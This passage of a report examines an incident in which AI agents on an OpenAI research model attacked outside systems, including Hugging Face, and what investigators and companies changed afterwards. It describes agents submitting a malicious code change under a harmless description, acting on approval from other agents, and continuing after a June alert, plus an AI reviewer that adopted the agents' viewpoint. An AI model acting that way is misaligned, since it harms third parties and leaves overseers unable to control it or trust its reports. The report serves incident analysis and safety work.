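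Rerunning a model with one circumstance changed gives stronger evidence. In this case, researchers could give the agents a way to report an impossible task, tell them truthfully what the scorer checks, or remove the message board, and see which change prevents the attack. They would need a properly sealed environment. The outside investigators could not try this because OpenAI had taken the reasonable precaution of putting the research model in restricted storage, where even its own researchers could not use it. OpenAI kept the model, so the experiments may be possible later.

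OpenAI did test one explanation by measuring how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI changed both at once, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered the rate.

An AI model that helps investigate an incident needs checking too. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI review did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the agent had approval, but that approval had come from other agents.

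The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have caught any. People could not have read so much material in six days, so the only realistic alternative to unreliable help was a far smaller investigation. People can still check a random sample by hand.

### Bring in outsiders and publish corrections

Outside investigators are useful only if they can ask for evidence the company did not plan to give them. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice and supplying most of what they requested. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

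METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets employees share confidential information. Each arrangement still depends on the company's consent.

Publishing quickly and getting the causes right can conflict. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI three days after its first disclosure, when the company promised a technical report but gave no date. The report took another month. Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its review, and later said that the hurry had limited its analysis. It was right to warn people early, but it presented an untested explanation with too much confidence. A first notice can state what happened and who may be affected, and leave the cause open. Anthropic publicly changed its explanation in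 September and released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its work.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by July 25, but four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. It has isolated its test environments more tightly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

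OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the test was easy. Staff had also received an alert in June and let the agents continue.

The new response rule may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response within about an hour would have been fast enough to limit an intrusion that spread over 13 hours, but too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

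To deal with the causes, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. New rules will set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a test in which a misconfigured exercise has no permitted solution. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company has also hardened its test environments and says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour.

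Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.
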